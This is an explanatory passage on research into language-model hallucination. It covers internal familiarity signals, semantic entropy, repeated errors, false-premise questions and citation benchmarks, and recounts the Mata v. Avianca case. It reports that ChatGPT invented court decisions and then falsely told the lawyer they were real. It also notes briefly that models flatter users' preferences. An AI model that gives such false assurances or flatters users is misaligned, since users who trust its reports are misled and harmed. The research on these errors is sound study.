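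Gemma did worse when asked directly whether it was sure it knew a name. It tended towards "Yes" even for unfamiliar names.

In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder also found internal directions that they could use to alter a model's tendency to confabulate, by which they mean making up facts about unknown entities. A direction is a pattern across the network's internal numbers, and researchers "steer" a model by adding a multiple of the pattern to those numbers.

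### Whether the signal normally controls the answer

Steering shows that a feature can change what a model does, but strong enough steering might have effects that the feature never has in ordinary use. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to be careful about what they conclude from finding information in a network.

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) first reproduced Ferrando and colleagues' steering result. Steering made Gemma decline 79% of 400 questions about unknown names, up from 33%. Che and Li then set the unknown-name feature to a high value that it reaches on ordinary questions. The share of questions Gemma declined rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

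Next, they matched questions about known names with questions about unknown ones. Gemma declined the questions about unknown names 27.7 percentage points more often. Copying the feature's value from those questions into the ones about known names reproduced only 12% of that difference, and this effect could again be due to chance.

In another test, they asked Gemma about the same subjects by common name and by rare alias, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for a video game. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common names, which also raised the value of the known-name feature. Copying that value into the questions with rare aliases did not improve accuracy, but copying the network's entire internal state at the same point recovered nearly all of the gain.

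These results are strong evidence against either feature being the switch on its own, but weaker evidence against a broader signal. Che and Li also tested such a signal, the average difference between the network's states on known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1, copying this signal reproduced 89% of the difference in declining, but removing it eliminated only 7%, perhaps because other parts of the network compensated. In Gemma, copying it reproduced 27% and removing it eliminated 61%. Lindsey and colleagues changed groups of features instead of single ones, but they, too, pushed the features well beyond their original activity, so their experiments leave a similar doubt.

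A model may also detect that a name is unfamiliar and answer anyway. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 about real places and invented ones such as Norlandia. From the fifth layer onwards, a simple classifier reading the model's internal state separated the two perfectly. The classifier might have relied on spelling, since invented names often look invented, but one component of the model also separated obscure real things from common ones almost perfectly.

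But when the researchers steered with the average difference between the invented and real cases, Gemma declined less often and made up more. The direction that did make it decline was nearly at right angles to the ones that detected invented names. When they turned a detection direction 15 degrees towards it, Gemma declined 60% of questions about plausible inventions such as the Treaty of Valmora, up from 13%.

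A larger model gave a similar result. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a feature in the reasoning model Qwen3.6-27B that distinguished known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.81, but steering with it did not make the model better at choosing when to decline. Removing 200 features at once raised wrong answers about known names from 62% to 77% and reduced right answers from 8% to zero.

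Developers may still be able to train a model to use such a signal. In *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues trained the benefits of steering into the model, so nobody has to intervene while it runs. They report that the improvement carries over to subjects outside the training examples.

### Models that answer by default

Haiku declines by default, but not all language models do. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked several small models 784 questions, many about events after the models' training data ended. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the recent questions that it did not answer correctly. For Qwen3-1.7B the figure was only about a third, and it never declined a question about earlier events, even though it got many of those wrong. Qwen3-1.7B answers by default, and its refusals seem to depend on a cue that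 the question is about something recent.

Kazei then steered Qwen towards declining on 30 questions it had answered wrongly. Nearly all the replies began with a typical refusal opening, such as "As of", but only 30% ended as refusals, and the others gave an answer. Forcing the model to begin with such an opening, without changing its internal state, had about the same effect.

Steering the other way turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers and hardly any into right ones. Qwen's correct answers stayed correct 93% of the time. The signal thus controls how the reply begins, and the rest of the reply depends largely on whether the model has the fact.

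### Predicting whether an answer is right

Deciding whether a name is familiar is easier than deciding whether a particular answer is right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic studied the harder task in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), using models of up to 52 billion parameters. They had a model answer a question and then asked it whether the proposed answer was true or false. The probability it gave to "True" was a useful guide to whether the answer was right, and it became more accurate when the model could also see several of its other attempts.

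They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether their answers would be right. They collected 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct ones as the target. The largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. Without further training, it scored 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.61 on completing passages of prose and 0.62 on mathematical word problems.

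Kadavath and colleagues point out that such a model might only be learning which questions are hard in general. To check, they compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different data. Each predicted its own results somewhat better than the other's. The predicted chance of a correct answer also rose when they added a document that helped to answer the question, so the predictions did not depend only on the question's wording.

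The same models were poor at rejecting all the options they were given. When the researchers replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

Ferrando and colleagues later found a feature in an earlier Gemma model that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 on questions the model had not declined. The feature is also active on news reports of fires whose cause is still under investigation, which suggests it represents missing information in general.

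Some of the high scores in this field may reflect the questions more than the model. If a test mixes easy questions about the past with questions about events after training, a detector can do well by looking for recent years in the text. Kazei therefore compared each detector with the best prediction made from the question's text and category alone. Qwen's internal state improved predictions of which answers would be right by at most about three percentage points, which is within the range of chance.

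Llama did much better. On PopQA, a set of factual questions of varying obscurity, its internal state added 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen. About four-fifths of its advantage remained when Kazei tested the detector on a different set of questions. A Qwen model larger than Llama did little better than the small one, so size does not explain the gap. Training may explain it. Meta trained Llama 3 to decline questions that it had answered confidently and wrongly, and Kazei found no equivalent in the published descriptions of Qwen3 and Gemma.

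### Knowing one's limits or recognising a name

A model can arguably know its limits, as a doctor does when phoning a colleague about an infection the doctor has never treated. One reason to think so is that Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known only if the model they were testing could state facts about it, so the features track what that model can do. The features also work across films, songs, cities and athletes, and they can change whether the model answers.

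The signal's reliance on familiarity is not an objection. The doctor may telephone simply because the name of the infection is unfamiliar, and people would still call that sensible. The predictions that Kadavath and colleagues studied also depended on more than how familiar the question was, since they rose when a relevant document was available. Similarly, Llama's internal state contained information about which answers would be right that was not in the questions.

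The best evidence for the opposing view is the Karpathy error. Someone who knows the limits of their knowledge can recognise Karpathy's name and still realise that they can't name any of his papers. Haiku's signal responded to the name, and Haiku answered the question about the paper. Cheang and colleagues found the same weakness in thousands of answers from other models, where errors about familiar subjects looked much like correct recall. The extra letter in "Michael Joordan" activates Gemma's unknown-name feature, although most readers would take it for a typing error. Qwen's refusals followed a cue about dates.

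The evidence that models recognize familiar subjects is much stronger than the evidence that they know which facts about those subjects they are missing. Recognition is still a limited form of knowing one's limits, because it can stop a model from inventing a career for a person it doesn't recognize. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that models might have self-knowledge, but say that it may be specific to recalling facts. Llama's results suggest that some models can also judge individual answers, though Qwen's show that training on text does not automatically produce this ability.

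A model does not always act on what it registers. Gemma's internal state distinguished Norlandia from real places, yet the model still made up answers to about 70% of questions about invented things. Similarly, a doctor who noticed that an infection was unfamiliar and prescribed a drug anyway would know the limits of their knowledge, but few people would praise their judgement.

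## One medical question asked many times: telling a stable error from an arbitrary one

Sotorasib is a lung cancer drug that blocks G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model asked "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Given the same instructions each time, it sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, a different mutation.

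Someone who asked only once would have seen a confident answer and had no reason to doubt it. Asking again exposes the problem, and Farquhar and colleagues built a detector based on that idea.

### Measuring disagreement in meaning

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Measuring it over exact wordings is misleading, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" would count as three different answers. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, so it counts these as one.

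The program first puts the same question to the model several times, usually ten, at a temperature of 1. It then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a second language model decides whether they do. "KRAS G12C" implies "KRAS", for example, but "KRAS" does not imply "KRAS G12C", so these would go into separate groups. Finally, the program computes

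SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of group c and the sum runs over all the groups. The full method gets P(c) from the probabilities that the model gave to the answers. A simpler version uses the share of answers that fall in each group. It performed about as well, and it works on chatbots that do not reveal their probabilities.

Suppose six of ten answers name G12C, three name G12D and one names EGFR, another protein that cancer drugs target. The three groups contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so the semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be zero if all ten answers agreed and 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10, if they all differed. A developer can set a threshold above which the system declines to answer or runs a search.

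The score does not show which answer is right. It would still be 0.90 if six answers named G12D and three named G12C, and it would be zero whether all ten named G12D or all ten named G12C.

The grouping can also go wrong. When the researchers asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The program put these in different groups and flagged a correct answer. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) points out that ten answers may also miss an alternative that the model would have given on an eleventh try.

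### What the method caught in 2024

The method worked well on questions about obscure facts. When asked what the protein STARD10 does, Meta's Llama 2 answered that it inhibits a growth pathway. When asked again, it gave the protein a role in the cell's skeleton, in the shuffling of genes before reproduction, and in the breakdown of fats. STARD10 carries fats. The variation among the answers showed that they were guesses.

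Longer texts need more steps, because a model may mention someone's family in one draft and their career in the next without being unsure of either. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 minor public figures and split them into 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each one three more times. Averaging the semantic entropy over the six questions identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

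The main scores come from Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models that developers replaced long ago. Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for picking out wrong answers, where 0.5 is chance. Entropy over exact wordings and a classifier using the model's internal state each scored 0.69. The older method of asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70.

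This test counted every wrong answer, including those a model would repeat each time. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that arbitrary errors made up a large part of the tested models' mistakes. They also suggest that models are better at registering what they don't know than earlier work had shown, though the models cannot report it. But a program has to compare the answers to detect the uncertainty, because each one sounds equally confident.

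The researchers say their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception or it makes a systematic error in reasoning.

### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 more responses to each question a model had answered wrongly. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 agreed with the original answer. Semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on the self-consistent errors, and between 0.82 and 0.92 on the others.

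That collapse happens partly by definition, since the researchers selected these errors for their agreement. The decline in other detectors is more informative. A classifier that read the model's internal state scored 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones, even when its training and test questions came from the same dataset.

Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors in these tests, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If that trend continues, resampling will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors. Using a second model may help more than resampling the first. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated one. Giving the classifier another model's internal state as that model read the answer improved its performance in all eight comparisons.

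Some models repeat their errors far more often than others. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) asked three small models questions about financial reports and sampled eight more answers to each. Qwen3-8B gave the same wrong answer every time on 19% of the questions, compared with 5% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen was more accurate than Llama, but nearly two-thirds of its errors were repeated every time, compared with about one-eighth of Llama's. A warning based on disagreement among the answers would therefore be much more useful to someone using Llama.

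Post-training may be one cause of stable errors. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five pretrained models with their post-trained versions on about 22,000 factual questions. They counted wrong answers to which the model gave an average probability of at least 95% per token. The post-trained versions gave 10 to 35 times as many of these answers, and 68% of them came out the same when the researchers sampled ten more answers.

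The largest multiple, for Qwen3-8B, is uncertain because the model's count rose from 50 to 1,768 in the main comparison but from 92 to 924 in another by the same team. Even the higher count was only about 13% of the model's errors.

Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on pretrained models and 0.51, almost chance, on post-trained ones. This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 result, because Farquhar and colleagues got their 0.79 from post-trained models too. The difference may be due to newer training methods or to the lower sampling temperature of 0.7, which makes any model repeat itself more.

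A model can repeat an answer without having a settled view of the subject. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer in every run on 28% of the questions tested from GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The answer key may have been wrong for a few of those questions. But when the researchers shuffled the options, the model's most common choice had the same content for only 56% of the questions, so some of the agreement was on an option's letter rather than its content.

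### The Moses illusion

People also give wrong answers to questions about things they know. The best-known example is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people say "two", although they know the ark was Noah's.

*Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) describes the 1981 experiment by Erickson and Mattson that introduced the Moses illusion. The experimenters warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable. Participants also knew the relevant facts, but they still gave the tempting answer 52% of the time. The illusion vanished when the question named Nixon instead of Moses. A leading explanation is that people match only part of a question to what they remember, and Moses is similar enough to Noah that they miss the substitution.

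Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people notice the mistake in a distorted question but answer out of politeness. They gave 200 people multiple-choice questions with the option "This question can't be answered in this form". Participants chose the tempting answer to about 53% of the distorted questions, and to 52% of those whose true subject they could later name.

In another experiment, some students gained 30 cents for each right answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one. They fell for 8.1 of 20 distorted questions on average, compared with 9.6 among students with no money at stake. A penalty for errors, which Kalai's team recommends for testing models, thus did little to help people who had not noticed that anything was wrong.

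Early chatbots made the same kind of mistake. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) wrote 50 new questions with a false premise, such as where on their bodies whales have gills. People gave the tempting answer 64% of the time, and a late version of GPT-3 gave it 72%. The researchers counted a model's answer as tempting only if the model stated the true fact when asked separately.

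Telling GPT-3 to check the question for invalid assumptions raised its share of correct answers from 18% to 54%. ChatGPT with GPT-4 got 88% right without that instruction, compared with 26% for people. The philosophy paper *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses the Moses illusion to urge caution about inferring from isolated failures that a model lacks an ability. People who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark can still understand the question and know that the story is about Noah.

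### Sorting errors by rewording the question

Kim and colleagues borrowed the linguists' term for this effect, "semantic illusion", to name a class of model errors. They start with a question that a model has answered wrongly and ask 30 paraphrases of it, none of which adds a hint, under several instructions and five sampling settings.

If any of these attempts produces the right answer, the error is a semantic illusion. If none does, but the model expresses doubt at least once, the researchers class the question as expressed uncertainty. If every answer is wrong and none expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. A confabulation is persistent in the sense that no rewording corrects it.

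The comparison with Moses is loose, because Kim and colleagues' questions have no false premise. But in both cases, someone who gives the wrong answer can give the right one when the question is asked in another form.

Average scores tend to hide such changes, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right can cancel out. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), rewording about 400 questions lowered GPT-4.1's share of right answers only from 76% to 74%, but many more individual answers could have changed. The rewording test therefore has to follow each question separately.

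Kim and colleagues applied the test to the small models Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using trivia questions and SimpleQA. When the models were told only to answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were persistent and 2% were classed as expressed uncertainty. When the instructions also allowed "I don't know", persistent errors fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions barely changed.

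### How 14 methods handled each kind of error

The researchers re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They gave each method only the original question, not the paraphrases or the labels. The table shows the average results for the seven methods that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty.

| | Persistent error | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
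|---|---|---|---|
| **Model told only to answer** | | | |
| Hallucination score (0 to 1) | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Errors missed | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Detected errors corrected | 4% | 30% | 0% |
| **"I don't know" also allowed** | | | |
| Hallucination score (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Errors missed | 50% | 36% | 31% |
| Detected errors corrected | 2% | 30% | 0% |

Semantic illusions were much easier to correct than persistent errors. Methods that supply outside information did best on persistent errors but corrected only about 20% of them. The researchers suggest that the added information often did not include the missing fact. They recommend rewording a question before running a search, since rewording may be enough.

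The detectors also flagged expressed uncertainty more often than confident error. Kim and colleagues consider this a failure, because a model that expresses doubt is not hallucinating. A detector could score well by flagging replies that already express uncertainty, yet miss half of the persistent errors that remain when the model is allowed to answer "I don't know".

The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. A question counts as expressed uncertainty if the model voices doubt in even one of the many attempts, so its reply to the original question may have been confident and wrong, and a detector would have been correct to flag it. Miss rates also varied widely across methods, each with a standard deviation of more than 20 percentage points.

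The best warning sign depended on the kind of error. Hedges in the wording worked best for expressed uncertainty. Persistent errors contain no hedges, and the methods that detected them best read the network's internal state, where other researchers had found features for known names. Comparing several answers worked best for correcting semantic illusions. Each of these groups contained only two to four methods, so the ranking could easily change with a few more.

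### What hallucination papers measure

Most research on hallucination does not separate stable errors from arbitrary ones. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers and found that 40% counted any factual error as a hallucination, even a hesitant one, while 35% counted only confident or plausible errors. Another 21% used the term for text that departs from a source document, and 4% for text that contradicts itself.

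Only 23% of the papers treated detecting hallucinations and estimating uncertainty as different tasks. About 15% passed the audit's checks on definition and uncertainty and also concluded that fixing the errors at least partly required new information. Most of those had not checked whether a different wording would have been enough.

Of the 24 first authors surveyed, 19 said that an important way to classify hallucinations is by whether the model lacks a fact or misapplies one it has. This was the most common choice. The respondents answered before seeing the new classification.

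### One word for two patterns

Farquhar et al. and Kim et al. use "confabulation" for nearly opposite patterns. The table shows how each team would classify a model that gets the Sotorasib question wrong at first, then answers it many more times in various wordings without expressing doubt.

| Later answers | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes G12C, sometimes G12D | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
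| Always G12D | Not confabulation | Confabulation |
| A different wrong target each time | Confabulation | Confabulation |

The definitions overlap in the last row. Kim and colleagues require every answer to be wrong, but the answers can differ. Both teams would therefore count DeepSeek's three dates for Kalai's birthday as confabulation, provided that no rewording of the question produced the right date.

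The teams also interpret the first row differently. Farquhar and colleagues attribute varying answers to a lack of knowledge. Kim and colleagues take a single right answer as a sign that the model can retrieve the fact, but unreliably.

One right answer in so many attempts may be luck. A model that guesses right one time in twenty has a 79% chance of getting at least one right answer in 30 independent tries. Right answers were uncommon among the semantic illusions. For the typical illusion question, Gemma was right on 17% of the paraphrases and Llama on 13%.

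Luck probably does not fully explain the semantic illusions, because the labels mostly stopped changing after about ten paraphrases. If most semantic illusions were lucky guesses, more attempts should have kept turning persistent errors into semantic illusions. The share of right answers is more informative than the label. A model that names G12C in nine wordings out of ten has a fairly stable answer that it sometimes fails to give, while one that splits evenly between G12C and G12D has no stable answer.

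A model that always says G12D has a stable answer, but a false one. A doctor who had learned the wrong mutation from a misprinted textbook would also repeat it every time, and we wouldn't call that guessing. Asking the doctor again would not reveal the error, but checking with a colleague or another book might.

Many persistent errors are less firm than this. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, nearly nine-tenths of them no longer counted as persistent once the instructions allowed "I don't know", almost all because the model then expressed doubt at least once. Those models had kept giving wrong answers partly because the instructions gave them no alternative.

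## Invented court cases and citations: why a model keeps going

Repeating a question exposes a guess only if the model starts afresh each time. In a conversation, its earlier answers stay in the context, and one false statement can lead to others that support it. Some of the best-known hallucinations are court decisions that a chatbot invented for a lawyer over several requests.

### Mata v. Avianca

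Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, sets a two-year limit for such claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period.

Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes how Schwartz got the cases from ChatGPT. He practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from press reports and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that a defendant's bankruptcy pauses the time limit. ChatGPT replied that the answer depended on the country where the lawsuit was filed, but then stated,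 without citing any cases, that a bankruptcy filing does pause the limit. Schwartz asked for case law in support, then for specific holdings, then for "more cases", and ChatGPT made them up.

One of them was Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, supposedly a 2019 decision by a federal appeals court. It listed three judges, a docket number and a citation to a volume of published decisions. The judges are real, though one sits on a different court, and the docket number and citation belong to unrelated cases. The case starts as Susan Varghese's claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes a complaint by Anish Varghese, who could not board an overbooked flight from Bangkok. Castel called the decision's legal analysis gibberish.

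The invented decision cited other decisions in support. Castel listed six that did not exist as cited, two of which had the names of real cases. Another six were real but did not contain the quoted words or did not support the point they were cited for. A second invented decision, Petersen v. Iran Air, cited itself as a precedent.

Schwartz trusted ChatGPT and wrote the court filing from its excerpts, without the full text of any of these decisions. Peter LoDuca, his colleague of more than 25 years, signed it on 1 March 2023 because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca, who trusted Schwartz, read the filing for style and looked up none of the cases.

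Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find seven of the decisions. The court could not find several of them either, and in April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies. The plaintiff's lawyers filed copies or excerpts of all but one, including six decisions that ChatGPT had written.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case and whether the others were fake. It replied that they were real and that he could find them in Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal databases. Schwartz first told the court that ChatGPT had assured him its content was reliable. He later said he had asked only after Castel raised the possibility of sanctions, and that the reply had confirmed his suspicions. Castel treated the conflicting accounts as evidence of bad faith.

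Schwartz knew of free websites where anyone can look up a decision by its citation. He had searched for Varghese but had not found it. He testified that he thought the case might be unpublished or hard to access, and never considered that ChatGPT could have invented it. Castel wrote that sloppy research alone would merely have been unreasonable, but found that Schwartz had consciously avoided confirming something he had good reason to suspect. On 22 June 2023, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name ChatGPT had put on an invented decision.

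### How one false statement leads to another

When Schwartz asked for case law, the context already contained ChatGPT's statement that a bankruptcy filing pauses the time limit. Legal texts usually follow such a statement with citations to courts that agree, so the model was likely to name agreeing cases whether or not any existed. Once the context contained one invented case, a request for more prompted the model to continue the list. Training that rewards guessing over saying "I don't know" also makes invented cases more likely.

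Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied this effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long obsolete. They wrote three kinds of yes-or-no questions, 1,500 in all: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. The models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before doing any working. GPT-3.5 got 40% of the answers right and GPT-4 only 17%.

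GPT-4 said, for example, that 9,677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. A reader expects a pair of factors after the words "not prime", but 9,677 is prime, so any pair the model gave would be wrong.

The researchers then started a new session and asked about each false reason separately, for instance whether 13 divides 9,677. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false reasons, and GPT-3.5 rejected 67%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models often had the knowledge to avoid the second error, and made it because it was consistent with the first, a pattern they call snowballing.

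The test may overstate how much the models knew. The right answer to nearly all the follow-up questions was "no", so a model that tended to answer "no" would have done well without recognising its mistakes.

The models made far fewer errors when told to think step by step before answering. They got none of the senator questions wrong, at most 10% of those on prime numbers and at most 30% of those on flights. Reasoning models now work this way by default, which removes the main cause of these errors. But a mistake in the working can still snowball into further mistakes. In one flight question, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, and then listed a third that did not exist. When GPT-4 still gave a wrong answer after thinking step by step, its working contained a snowballed error about 95% of the time.

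*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to the associations a model learns between pieces of text. A false premise or a repeated wrong answer in the context strengthens the association with the false conclusion. Similarly, a mention of *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely, even when that is the wrong answer.

ChatGPT's assurance that the invented case Varghese was real resembles how some patients with brain damage defend a false memory when someone questions it, but it may have a simpler explanation. If Schwartz asked in the same conversation, the context already contained the case's name, court and citation, and in ordinary text a case with all of these nearly always exists. Asking in a new conversation would have removed that influence, but ChatGPT could still have guessed wrongly, so the reliable check was to look the case up.

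### Testing citations over a conversation

Many chatbots can now search the web, which should make it easier to cite real sources. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (February 2026) tested how much this helps models released in the second half of 2025. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones.

The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. One legal question is whether a witness may testify that, the night before an alleged assault, a mechanic spoke of visiting his mother 1,000 miles away.

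After the tested model answers, another model plays the user and writes a follow-up question based on the conversation so far. This happens twice, so each conversation has three answers. In the three fields other than programming, the instructions require the tested model to cite a source for every factual claim.

To mark these answers, the researchers use a third model with access to a search engine. It picks out individual claims that cite a source, searches for the source and reads the relevant parts of its full text, including PDFs. It then checks whether the source exists and matches the citation, and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

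The second check catches errors that a search for the title would miss. In the researchers' example, a claim describes the SimpleQA benchmark as including time-sensitive knowledge. The cited paper exists, but the benchmark's questions had to have answers that do not change over time.

For programming, the marker counts a whole response as a hallucination if it contains any invented package, import or function. The table shows the percentage of these responses for programming, and the percentage of claims that failed a check for everything else.

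| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Web search cut Opus 4.5's average rate from 60% to 30%, with nearly all of the improvement in research and medicine. Opus did slightly worse at programming with search, and search made little difference to GPT-5.2 on legal questions. Specialised legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools.

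These rates are much higher than the share of sources that the models invented. On research questions, search reduced the share of Opus's claims that failed the first check from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share that failed the second from 83.9% to 29.5%. With search, 29.6% of its claims failed at least one check, so about 23 in every 100 cited a real source that did not support them. Such claims made up roughly three-quarters of Opus's errors with search and nearly nine-tenths of GPT-5.2's.

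Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because paper titles appear all over the web, while the details often appear only in the papers themselves. The models also could not open PDFs directly from the links they found, so they sometimes cited papers they had not read in full.

The marking is strict. A legal citation, for example, fails if the year or page number is wrong, even if the case is real, and a description fails if the source supports only part of it. These errors matter to a lawyer, but they are less serious than inventing Varghese. The marking model also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims, it agreed with two human readers 97% of the time on whether a source existed and 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The readers agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The marking is therefore reliable enough to show the large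 effect of search on research questions, but small differences between models are less certain.

Reasoning helped some models. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 28.8% at the low setting and 25.7% at the high one, though it was higher at the medium setting than at the low one. Opus's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. With more reasoning, both models cited more sources, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

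### Errors that return in later answers

In the three fields that required citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues often saw the same false reference again, so they attribute the rise to models building on their own earlier mistakes. Among the wrong references in models' first answers to research questions, the share that returned in a later answer ranged from 3.7% (16 of 433) for DeepSeek-Reasoner to 20.5% (34 of 166) for GPT-5.2 without reasoning.

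This is modest evidence for snowballing. Most wrong references did not reappear, although an early mistake can also lead to different mistakes, as in Zhang's experiments. Some references might have reappeared even if the model could not see its first answer, since models make some errors every time someone asks. A better test would ask the model the same follow-up question with and without the earlier mistake in the context.

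In programming, the rates fell over the conversation. The first request was usually broad, such as building a program, and later ones were narrower, such as fixing one function, which left less room for invention. The form of the later requests can therefore outweigh the effect of old mistakes in the context. Schwartz's requests also became narrower, but they asked for cases that supported one argument, and such cases may not have existed.

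### Obscure subjects and invented ones

Fan and colleagues also wanted to know whether models invent facts about anything unfamiliar or only about certain subjects. They wrote 350 short questions, some about things that do not exist and others about real but obscure ones. One was about the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real artwork by Abir Karmakar. Another was about which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian* by Aisha K. Belmonte, an artwork the researchers had made up.

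Models declined to answer questions about invented artworks and papers more often than questions about obscure real ones, and they gave more false answers about the real ones. The researchers attribute this to the training data, where an obscure work leaves a few traces and an invented one leaves none. Those traces may make a guess worthwhile without providing the answer.

This fits Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake about Andrej Karpathy's papers. It also means that a test using only invented subjects would overstate a model's ability to recognise its limits.

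This result is compatible with ChatGPT's invention of Varghese, a case that could not have been familiar because it did not exist. Schwartz initially asked for cases on a point of law, and his request contained no unfamiliar name that might have led the model to decline. The name first appeared in the model's own answer. A model that reliably declines questions about unknown cases could therefore still invent one when someone asks for an example.

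### Why newer models rarely invent references

In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. In *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. These models rarely invented a citation, though some others still did.

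The two Stanford researchers repeated 50 well-known findings about language models in this way. They tested 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to each effect. They call a finding expired if, by September 2026, the trend had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. Of the findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had strengthened.

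Several findings no longer hold, including that models invent citations, miscount letters, and give up correct answers when a user objects. Three effects became stronger: models' preference for their own writing, their tendency to praise what the user prefers, and their poor random-number generation.

A fault can count as "expired" and still occur. If the researchers measured the effect as the share of fake citations, a fifth of 55% would still leave 11% fake, and a single model could be well above the trend. The prompts had also been public since 2023, so developers could have used them to find and fix this fault. Even so, the change is large, and the claim that chatbots routinely invent references is out of date for the best models.

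HalluHard's high rates do not contradict this, because most of the errors that remained with web search were not invented references. A literature review that cites only real papers can still misreport all of them. Walters and Wilder checked whether the cited works existed, while HalluHard also checks whether they support the claims.

The tasks also differ. A model writing a literature review can stick to well-known papers. HalluHard's questions often concern obscure papers or specific medical guidelines, and its follow-up questions require more detail. Queen and Zou found that hallucinations in specialised fields and invented software packages had declined but not disappeared.

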